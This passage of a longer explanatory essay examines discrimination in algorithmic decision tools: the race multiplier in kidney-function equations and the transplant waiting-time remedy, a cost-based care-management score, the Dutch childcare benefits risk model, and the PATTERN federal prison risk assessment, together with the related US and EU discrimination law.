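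The multiplier came from a statistical analysis. *Kidney function estimation equations* reports that the researchers fitted the equation to 8,254 people and checked it on 3,896 others. They had a directly measured GFR for each person and, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, used stepwise regression, a method that tries out possible inputs and keeps those that improve the prediction. Race improved the prediction. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reports that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without a race term, the equation would have underestimated Black participants' kidney function on average, and the multiplier removed that average error.

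The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. But the equation had no input for muscle, so a slight Black man got the multiplier and a white bodybuilder did not. The equation also offered only two options, Black or not Black, and none for patients of mixed ancestry. In 2011, Toni Martin questioned the practice in the *American Journal of Kidney Diseases*, but hospitals kept using it for another decade.

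In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a joint task force on the question. It spent more than ten months comparing the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy and the consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. It recommended that all American laboratories immediately switch to a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race:

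eGFR = 142 × min(*S*/κ, 1)ᵅ × max(*S*/κ, 1)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.012 (if female)

The values of κ stayed the same, but α changed to −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The equations compare as follows for the man in the example.

| Equation | Score at a creatinine level of 3.4 | Creatinine level at which he reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not Black | 19.9 | 3.39 |
| 2009, patient Black | 23.1 | 3.83 |
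| 2021, any patient | 21.1 | 3.56 |

The 2021 equation deleted the multiplier and made other changes. A Black man of this age now reaches the cutoff earlier than before, while a white man reaches it slightly later.

### Restoring lost waiting time

Congress created the national transplant network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), in 1984. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, has run it since 1986 under a federal contract. According to OPTN, its board voted on June 27, 2022 to ban estimates that use race, and the ban took effect a month later. But the ban did nothing for Black patients already on the waiting list, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out.

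So the network adopted a second policy, which required every kidney transplant program, from January 5, 2023, to review its waiting list and apply for extra waiting time for the Black candidates whom the old calculation had held back. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) gave the programs until January 3, 2024 to finish. To qualify, a candidate had to have joined the list before the 2022 ban, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. The hospital also needed a record showing that the candidate's score was above 20 with race in the calculation and would have been 20 or less without it. The review could not reduce a patient's waiting time.

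Dexter Welch, for example, was a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville whose waiting time ran from April 2018, when he started dialysis. In late 2023, the hospital found a test result from September 11, 2011, which was 23 with the multiplier and 19 without it. The network added 2,417 days (about six and a half years) to his waiting time, giving him 6.62 more points. But the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of his poor health, so he could not receive a kidney regardless of his points.

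For most candidates, the extra time was shorter but came while they could still use it. Rohan Khazanchi of Boston Medical Center and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, 31 percent of them Black. According to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), 21,119 candidates received extra time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of about 51,000 years. After the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then drifted slowly downward. The rate for everyone else showed the same downward drift but no significant rise beforehand, so a general change in the transplant system is less likely to explain the increase.

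Candidates compete for each kidney by rank, so moving one person up moves others down. An editorial published with the study therefore went too far in treating the result as proof that helping Black patients had not deprived anyone else of a kidney. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that Khazanchi himself cautioned that other patients may have been unaffected because more kidneys became available in those years.

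The policy also missed many people. One transplant center identified 274 eligible Black patients. By April 2024, 109 had received extra time, while 104 had not because the center lacked their laboratory records, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Others had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Patients with regular care before their kidneys failed were more likely to have the necessary blood test on file. Patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant, because their scores looked too good, were not on any list to review.

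Only Black candidates could receive the extra time, but the transplant network required evidence that the multiplier had delayed the particular patient. In this respect, its policy is closer to the backdated seniority in *Teamsters* than to Seattle's racial tiebreaker, which favored any student whose race would help balance a school. No one appears to have sued over the policy directly, but the Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* reports that America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued the federal health department for records about such reforms.

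### The case for keeping race in the equation

Some kidney doctors opposed the change, and their best argument was about accuracy. The difference in average creatinine that prompted the multiplier remains, whatever causes it, so the 2021 equation tends to make Black patients' kidneys look slightly worse than they are and other patients' kidneys look slightly better, according to *CYSTATIN C*. For patients who are not Black, the 2009 equation is more accurate. The European federation of clinical laboratories still recommends the 2009 equation, but without the multiplier.

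*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that deleting the multiplier alone would have produced a larger error for Black adults than refitting the whole equation did. But refitting raised most other people's scores and lowered the estimated number of American adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Some of the people no longer counted may have the disease.

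How much an error matters depends on what doctors use the score for. A score that is a little too low helps a patient who needs a transplant, because their waiting time starts sooner. But doctors also use the score to set drug doses and to decide whether someone may donate a kidney, and the same error can lead them to prescribe too small a dose or needlessly refuse a donor.

The choice of equation may matter less for routine diagnosis than the argument over it suggests. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, found that the 2021 equation gave lower scores to people of African descent but left nearly everyone in the same category. When a score is close to a hard cutoff, however, a few points can decide whether someone starts earning time this year or in three years.

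A better blood test, which measures the protein cystatin C, would avoid most of this dispute because estimates that use it do not seem to vary by race. But the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it. The accuracy argument is a good reason to be careful about what replaced the multiplier, but a weaker reason to keep the multiplier itself, because it was accurate only on average and hospitals applied it to individuals.

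### Who is responsible for the multiplier?

At least ten people have sued UNOS over the multiplier since 2023, according to Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026). Most of the legal argument is about whose rule it was, which was never in question with segregation statutes. Researchers wrote the multiplier, hospitals submitted the scores, and the network ranked patients by them, all without an order from any legislature.

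In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024), UNOS told a federal court in Los Angeles that it had merely not forbidden the multiplier. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong let the claim proceed under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. She found it plausible that UNOS had "encouraged and allowed" the practice, partly because UNOS later banned it. She dismissed Randall's request for an injunction because he had received a kidney after he sued. In February 2026, she was considering whether he could represent other patients in a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). In September 2026, UNOS again defended its position when it asked a court to dismiss a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores,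 according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

Welch faced a different obstacle because he had to prove intent, and both defendants said that nobody had adopted the multiplier to hurt Black patients. The judge still found Welch's allegations sufficient, since hospitals applied the multiplier to Black patients "entirely because of their race" and the defendants allegedly knew that the evidence for it was weak. But Welch lost his Title VI claim against UNOS because Title VI covers only organizations that receive federal *assistance*, and the judge concluded that the government was paying UNOS for a service. The claim against Vanderbilt went forward.

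The kidney equation therefore nearly fits the definition of de jure segregation. It named a race in writing, and a network that Congress had created relied on it. But its purpose was accuracy rather than separation, and most of its users were private. It fits more easily into the American legal category of disparate treatment, which does not require a hostile motive, though a plaintiff still has to find a defendant whom the statute covers.

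### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The second formula came from software that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

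The software used each patient's age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, medications and past medical bills, but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost over the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their predicted costs were at or above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

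The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking only its cost predictions would have revealed little wrong with it. The researchers also compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

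The cause was the use of expected spending as the label for need. The bills and the predictions of spending were accurate, but spending did not reflect need equally for Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggested that Black patients often find it harder to get to a doctor, have less reason to trust one, and may get different treatment once there. Whatever the reasons, the software gave a very sick Black patient who had received little care a score similar to that of a healthier white patient who had received plenty.

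The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

That often-quoted result came from using race to decide whom to swap. The researchers also tested a fix that a hospital could apply without knowing anyone's race. They trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, changing only what each one predicted. In the model that predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0 percent in the model that predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent in the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the Black share,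 but left it well below the share in the simulation.

### What happened after the study

The researchers contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then built a combined prediction of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In a letter, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless UnitedHealth could show that the results were not discriminatory. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information its customers were supposed to consider.

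The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer et al., 2021) described the same kind of error, biased labels, in tools that other insurers and hospitals were using. Pierson, Cutler, Leskovec and colleagues (2021) found a biased label in the way doctors grade knee X-rays. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade on the standard scale, and that scale explained only 9 percent of the racial gap in pain. The team trained a model to predict patients' own pain reports from the same kind of X-rays, and its scores explained 43 percent of the gap. Much of the gap was therefore linked to features visible in the X-rays that the standard scale had missed.

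Leaving race out of a formula is not always safe, even with a good label. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined predictions of colorectal cancer based partly on family history, which was less useful for predicting cancer in Black participants. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the group that might get extra screening. The kidney multiplier delayed care for Black patients, while a race term here could speed it up, so whether a formula names race tells us little about whether it will help or harm them.

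### Deleting a line and changing a label

The multiplier was easy to remove because it was a separate step in a published equation. A hospital could also take an old blood test, calculate the score with and without race, and see whether the patient had lost time. Courts in school segregation cases have almost never had a calculation like that.

Even here, the answer depends on what replaces the rule. The man in the example would qualify for extra time if his hospital just deleted the multiplier, because his score would have been 19.9. Under the 2021 equation, his score would have been 21.1, and he would get no extra time. Welch's two scores, 23 and 19, are consistent with deleting the slightly larger multiplier, 1.21, from an older equation.

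Nobody could fix the cost-prediction software by deleting a line in the same way, because race was not an input and the arithmetic worked as its makers intended. A company had still chosen the label and could change it. But changing the label did not identify whom to compensate, because a patient selected under one label might not be selected under another, and no label was obviously correct. It is also much harder to give someone the nurse's visits she should have had in 2014 than to use an old blood test to restore a patient's place in a queue.

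The two cases also fall into different legal categories. The company picked cost because insurers care about it and the data are easy to get, so a court would probably see no discriminatory purpose. The disparity is de facto because it came from unequal access to care, which nobody had traced to a particular official act. A plaintiff would most naturally claim disparate impact.

Philosophers have looked for a moral test that does not depend on these categories. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a world without the relevant injustice. If not, they advise more caution about using it to impose burdens. A postcode fails this test if it predicts missed loan payments only because of past segregation. The test handles the cost label less well because it catches evidence that injustice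 makes more useful, whereas injustice made cost a worse guide to illness. Spending would track illness better in a fairer world, so cost would pass, even though relying on it in the actual world leaves sick Black patients out.

Federal health regulators have tried to cover both kinds of tool. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", including AI and clinical algorithms, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule, but only as far as they dealt with gender identity. The court left the provision on decision tools in place, and a June 2026 government notice in the Federal Register confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force.

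The rule fits the kidney equation better than the cost software. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. A hospital searching for race would have found the multiplier at once. It might also have found the cost software, which used age and sex, but the list of inputs would not have revealed a problem with race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the software, but proving a violation from unequal results alone has probably become harder since July 2026, when the health department removed the effects-based provisions from its separate Title VI regulations (LeadingAge, 2026).

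A growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools with an explicit race term, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), although Oza counted dozens still in use in March. As these tools disappear, a larger share of the remaining disparities will come from labels and other choices that a search for the word "race" cannot find.

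## Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits risk model

In the kidney cases, plaintiffs struggled to attribute the rule to anyone because researchers, hospitals and a private network had each supplied part of it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a single government body, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, trained and used the risk model. From 2013, the office used it to score applications for childcare benefit and find those most likely to contain errors. For at least two and a half years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The most detailed public account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020 after searching the office's files and questioning its staff.

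About 583,000 households received the benefit at that time. The benefit covers between a third and 96 percent of a family's childcare costs, depending on income. The office pays in advance, later works out what the family was entitled to, and reclaims any excess. Paying before checking leaves room for fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names, and sent them home with a little cash. The case increased the pressure that politicians had been putting on the office since 2011 to fight fraud.

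### How the model scored an application

The model learned from past applications that the office had classified as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, including the number of children and the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each round of training produced a scorecard listing the indicators and the points for each possible answer. On the scorecard for May 2018, the citizenship indicator was worth either 8 points or −1. The head of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, but that only a combination of indicators could make the score high.

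Each month, the office scored all the applications and sent the 100 highest-scoring ones to employees for a manual check. It also said that, in principle, it checked every application that scored above 0.8. The employees could not see which indicators had produced a score. A check could delay the family's payments, and the office usually asked the parents for documents. If the documents satisfied the employee, the office paid the benefit and any arrears.

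Nationality has some bearing on entitlement to the benefit, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit both met the residence condition, yet the model scored both as riskier than a Dutch citizen. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that an indicator of lawful residence would have been more informative about entitlement and relied less on nationality. It therefore concluded that the office did not need to use citizenship in this way, which made the practice unlawful under data protection law. It also found the practice discriminatory, because the office had no objective justification for treating Dutch citizens and non-citizens differently.

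The finance minister later explained that the office had added the indicator because of what its earlier checks had found. Those findings are weak support for the indicator if officials were already checking foreign applicants more closely, since they would then have found more of those applicants' mistakes. This is hard to test because the office kept no records of the model's training before March 2016. The office dropped the indicator by October 2018 because retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped predict errors, and fairness apparently played no part in the decision.

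### How a small error became a large debt

The score only started a check. The worst harm came from how the office responded to mistakes. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the cost, was enough for the office to reclaim the entire benefit.

Suppose a low-income family has a childcare bill of €15,000, and the benefit covers 96 percent of it, or €14,400. The parents should pay the remaining €600 but pay only €500. Under this approach, they could have to repay the full €14,400 because they were €100 short. A high-income family with the same bill would have received about €5,000, so the same mistake would cost it roughly a third as much.

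Employees could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If that parent had to repay more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to allow repayment in installments. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

These repayment rules, the most destructive part of the system, did not mention nationality and so were neutral on their face. The citizenship indicator mattered because it made the rules more likely to be applied to foreign parents.

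### What officials did without the model

Officials also searched for nationalities themselves, and this became known before the model did. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, Nextens reported. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, stopped receiving the benefit. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete.

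When investigators received a tip about organized fraud, they routinely looked up the nationalities of the families concerned, including second nationalities. They thought a shared nationality might be a sign of organized abuse. The regulator found no evidence that these checks had ever helped an investigation.

In January 2014, the benefits office pulled the records of all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. It did so after tax inspectors found false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 tax returns filed from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The office's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens never learned why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands. A month later, the office pulled the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants after two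 identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again.

The regulator found that both the model and the searches discriminated by nationality. It found no racial discrimination in either, because it saw no aim of distinguishing people by race or ethnic origin and thought the office could not have foreseen such a result. Amnesty International called the use of the model racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because the model scored people differently depending on whether they were Dutch.

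The regulator's narrower conclusion fits the model better than it fits the officials. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as only Dutch, so its citizenship indicator could not single out Dutch citizens who belonged to ethnic minorities. The officials' searches could, because they included second nationalities. Officials also described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, so this remark reveals a lot about the officials but does not explain the indicator. It is still hard to accept that nobody could have foreseen an ethnic effect from the model, because noncitizens in the Netherlands are obviously more likely than citizens to belong to ethnic minorities.

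### The fine and the compensation

A parliamentary inquiry examined the whole policy on childcare benefit fraud, not just the model. In December 2020, it called the injustice to parents unprecedented and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face an investigation.

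In November 2021, the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three violations: keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file until June 2020, using nationality in the risk model, and using nationality to investigate organized fraud. The minister accepted the findings. The fine penalized the state but did not compensate the parents.

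A separate compensation scheme promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money. Amnesty International warned that others would wait for years. It also objected that the scheme did nothing about discrimination as such, and asked for compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch.

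To identify those parents, the office could recalculate past scores without the indicator, as hospitals did with old kidney tests. It would need the original applications and scorecards, and it would have to choose between deleting the citizenship points and retraining the model without them. Retraining could give more weight to other indicators and select different families. The Dutch have also not settled the broader question of whether to use such models. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

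### Direct and indirect discrimination

No Dutch statute required the tax authority to treat foreigners as riskier, so this was not discrimination by statute like school segregation in Virginia. But de jure segregation also covers deliberate official action, and officials chose to put citizenship into the model. The main difference is purpose, since as far as anyone has shown, the people who built the model wanted to find errors, not to keep foreigners away from childcare.

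That difference matters less in Europe, because discrimination law there mainly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which every member state must implement, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin (de Vries, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, 2025). Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other EU laws apply similar definitions to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

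Under EU law, a plaintiff does not have to prove intent for either kind of discrimination. In 1990, the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch training center had refused to hire because she was pregnant. The center considered her the best candidate, but its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the financial motive made no difference. American constitutional law requires proof of a discriminatory purpose when a rule is neutral on its face.

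The possible defenses depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect under EU law. Someone accused of indirect discrimination can argue that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal. EU law usually allows only a few specific exceptions for direct discrimination, so a model's accuracy is normally no defense.

The Dutch indicator explicitly treated people differently because of their nationality, without using a proxy. But the Racial Equality Directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality. The regulator therefore relied on data protection law, human rights treaties and the Dutch constitution. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently by nationality, and the tax authority had none. Whether nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin would have mattered much more in a claim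 under the directive.

### Whether a proxy can discriminate directly

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that some models that never see a protected trait still discriminate directly, for either of two reasons that courts already accept in cases about human decisions. Many lawyers had assumed that such models could discriminate only indirectly.

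A criterion can be so closely tied to a trait that using it amounts to using the trait, as with pregnancy and sex. A model may find such a criterion in ordinary data, or build one by combining several inputs. A protected trait can also influence a decision-maker, even unconsciously. If managers gave women lower ratings because they were women, a model trained on those ratings will pass the bias on. An employer should not get a more lenient rule by putting software between the managers and the applicants.

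*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes an early example from a British medical school in the 1980s. To make admissions more consistent, an employee wrote a program to select applicants by imitating the choices of earlier human selectors. Because the selectors had favored white men, he gave women and non-white applicants negative weights. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. Anyone who read the program could see the weights, but a modern model trained on the same decisions might get similar results from applicants' schools and hobbies. By Adams-Prassl and his coauthors' argument, a school using such a model should not escape a finding of direct discrimination just because the model found those substitutes by itself.

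The main objection is that most proxies are imperfect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that finds that 90 percent of people with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. If it rejects everyone in that group, one rejected person in ten does not have dark skin. British courts have generally required an exact match before they treat a criterion as equivalent to a protected trait, and few inputs to a model would meet that standard. If courts accepted much looser matches, most indirect discrimination would count as direct discrimination, and organizations could no longer justify useful criteria that happen to correlate with sex or ethnic origin.

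The argument from biased decision-makers avoids the problem of imperfect proxies but is hard to prove. A model has no attitudes, so a plaintiff would have to show that prejudice affected the old decisions and that the model reproduced its effects. The people who made those decisions may also have worked for a different organization from the one that uses the model.

Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, agrees that intent does not separate direct from indirect discrimination, but he distinguishes them by the model's inputs. He imagines four employers with hiring models, two that use gender as an input and two that use only proxies for it. In each pair, one employer aims to avoid hiring women and the other does not. On his working assumption, both models that use gender discriminate directly, and neither of the others does. He treats the decision to build a model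 as a separate act, so an employer who picks proxies in order to exclude women still discriminates directly in choosing them. But Thomsen asks readers to grant his assumption about proxies rather than arguing for it, so it does not refute Adams-Prassl and his coauthors.

His example does suggest that their argument is strongest for those of his substitutes that predict job performance only because they correlate with gender. Height, for instance, may have nothing to do with the job itself. An employer who uses it then learns only about gender from it, and it seems reasonable to treat this as using gender. The distance between a family's home and its childcare provider may also correlate with ethnic origin, but a very long distance could be a sign that something in the application is wrong. A court would have better reason to treat that indicator as indirect discrimination and let the office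 try to justify it.

### Denmark's housing law

Denmark used a similar category in a statute. Its public housing law targets "transformation areas", formerly called "hard ghetto areas". These are neighborhoods that do badly on measures such as unemployment, crime, education and income, and where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for the last five years. The law requires a plan to reduce the share of public family housing in each area by 2030, and landlords have ended some tenants' leases as a result. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen went to court, and the High Court of Eastern Denmark referred questions from five sets of proceedings to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Danish public housing legislation may constitute direct and indirect discrimination*.

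The Danish category is closer to ethnic origin than the Dutch indicator was. A Danish citizen born in Copenhagen can count as a "descendant" if her parents were immigrants, whereas the Dutch model treated every Dutch citizen alike. The term "Western" is not purely geographic, since it covers Australia and New Zealand as well as the whole EU. In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the court, concluded that the distinction was clearly ethnic even though "non-Western" covers more than a hundred nationalities, as *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* explains.

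The court's Grand Chamber was more cautious when it ruled in case C-417/23 on December 18, 2025. It held that the law might discriminate, directly or indirectly, and left the Danish court to decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) summarizes the ruling as holding that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background. Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough by itself. But a criterion that covers many ethnic groups can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin, and a court may consider documents lawmakers produced while drafting the law.

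The Danish court has to compare neighborhoods to decide whether tenants suffered worse treatment. Suppose two estates have the same unemployment, crime, education and income, but non-Western immigrants and their descendants make up 49 percent of residents on one and 51 percent on the other. Only the second can become a transformation area, so its tenants face a greater risk of losing their homes. That greater risk can count as less favorable treatment.

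If the Danish court finds no direct discrimination, it must still consider indirect discrimination. Denmark says the law promotes social cohesion and integration. Like Seattle, which used race to assign some students to schools, Denmark is sorting people by origin to mix them. The court would have to ask whether the law serves that goal consistently, given that it does not apply to equally poor neighborhoods with fewer immigrants, and whether it respects the tenants' right to their homes.

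The ruling gives some support to Adams-Prassl and his coauthors, because under it a criterion can discriminate directly without naming an ethnic group. But not every input that correlates with ethnicity would meet its test for direct discrimination. Without other evidence, the Dutch citizenship indicator would probably not count as ethnic discrimination under this test, since nationality alone is not enough. The officials' lists of second nationalities and their remarks about Caribbean families would make a stronger case.

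## Risk scores that a statute requires, built on police records

The US Congress required a risk model for federal prisons, whereas no Dutch statute told the tax authority to build one. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a system for predicting which prisoners will reoffend, and to assess everyone serving a federal sentence. The department built PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Prison staff still use it, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026).

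### How points become a category

PATTERN scores prisoners using four tables of points, which the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) prints in full. The tables draw on 15 items, including age, criminal history, past violence and escapes, education, drug treatment, misconduct in prison, and completed programs. No table uses all 15, and none uses race or home address. Men and women each have a general table, which predicts any new arrest (except for minor traffic offenses) or return to federal prison within three years, and a second table, which predicts an arrest for violence.

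The man in this example is 28 and in prison for fraud. He has a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem, and no record of violence, escape or prison misconduct. He also has five criminal history points, which federal sentencing rules assign for earlier sentences. The last column shows a woman with the same record.

| Item | Man, general | Man, violence | Woman, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 to 29 | 28 | 16 | 24 |
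| Four to six criminal history points | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 20 | 34 |
| Category | Medium | Low | Low |

On the men's general table, a score of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high. The worse of a prisoner's two categories counts, so this man is a medium risk. Turning 30 would take seven points off his score and make him a low risk. Completing two of the programs that count toward the score would also make him a low risk, but he might wait a long time for a place. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the files of 16 prisoners for its January 2026 report *Federal Prisons* and found that ten had waited more than two years for at least one program.

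A prisoner's risk category affects how soon they can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days, which can move them earlier to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days instead, which adds up to 120 more days of credit over about two years. Medium- and high-risk prisoners must also petition the warden before they can use their credits. Many violent, sexual and drug convictions rule out credits, so the category affects release for only some of the people the tool scores. In the institute's study, 57 percent of the men and 88 percent of the women had convictions that allowed the extra credit.

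NPR found that mathematical errors and other flaws in earlier versions of the table had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category (Connecticut Public, 2022). The department rebuilt the table and introduced version 1.3, still the latest, in May 2022. The attorney general also moved the cutoffs, which reduced the racial gap in categories but did not make the scores equally accurate across groups.

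### The official results by race and sex

The most recent revalidation covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the researchers calculated each person's score from old records. If one man was picked at random from those rearrested or returned to prison within three years, and another from those who were not, the first had the higher general score about 78 percent of the time. Among minimum-risk men, 10 percent were rearrested or returned to prison, compared with 31 percent at low risk, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high.

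The tool therefore predicts arrests fairly well overall, but its results in the general tables differed greatly by group. In the table below, the false positive rate is the percentage of people with no new arrest or return whom PATTERN had rated medium or high.

| Group | Men rated medium or high | Men arrested or returned | Men, false positive rate | Women rated medium or high | Women arrested or returned | Women, false positive rate |
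|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 43% | 19% | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Black | 59% | 50% | 41% | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 42% | 23% | 15% | 28% | 9% |
| Native American | 65% | 72% | 41% | 25% | 55% | 11% |
| Asian | 26% | 28% | 12% | 11% | 17% | 1% |

The figures for Asian and Native American women come from only 96 and 248 people.

The researchers also compared people with the same general score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest or return, and Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely. Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women, a wider gap than the 6.9 points in the previous year's study. PATTERN therefore overstated these groups' risk relative to that of white prisoners. It understated the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points and of Native American women by 11.1. On the violence table, however, Black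 men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have an arrest for violence, so PATTERN understated their relative risk.

### What Congress mandated

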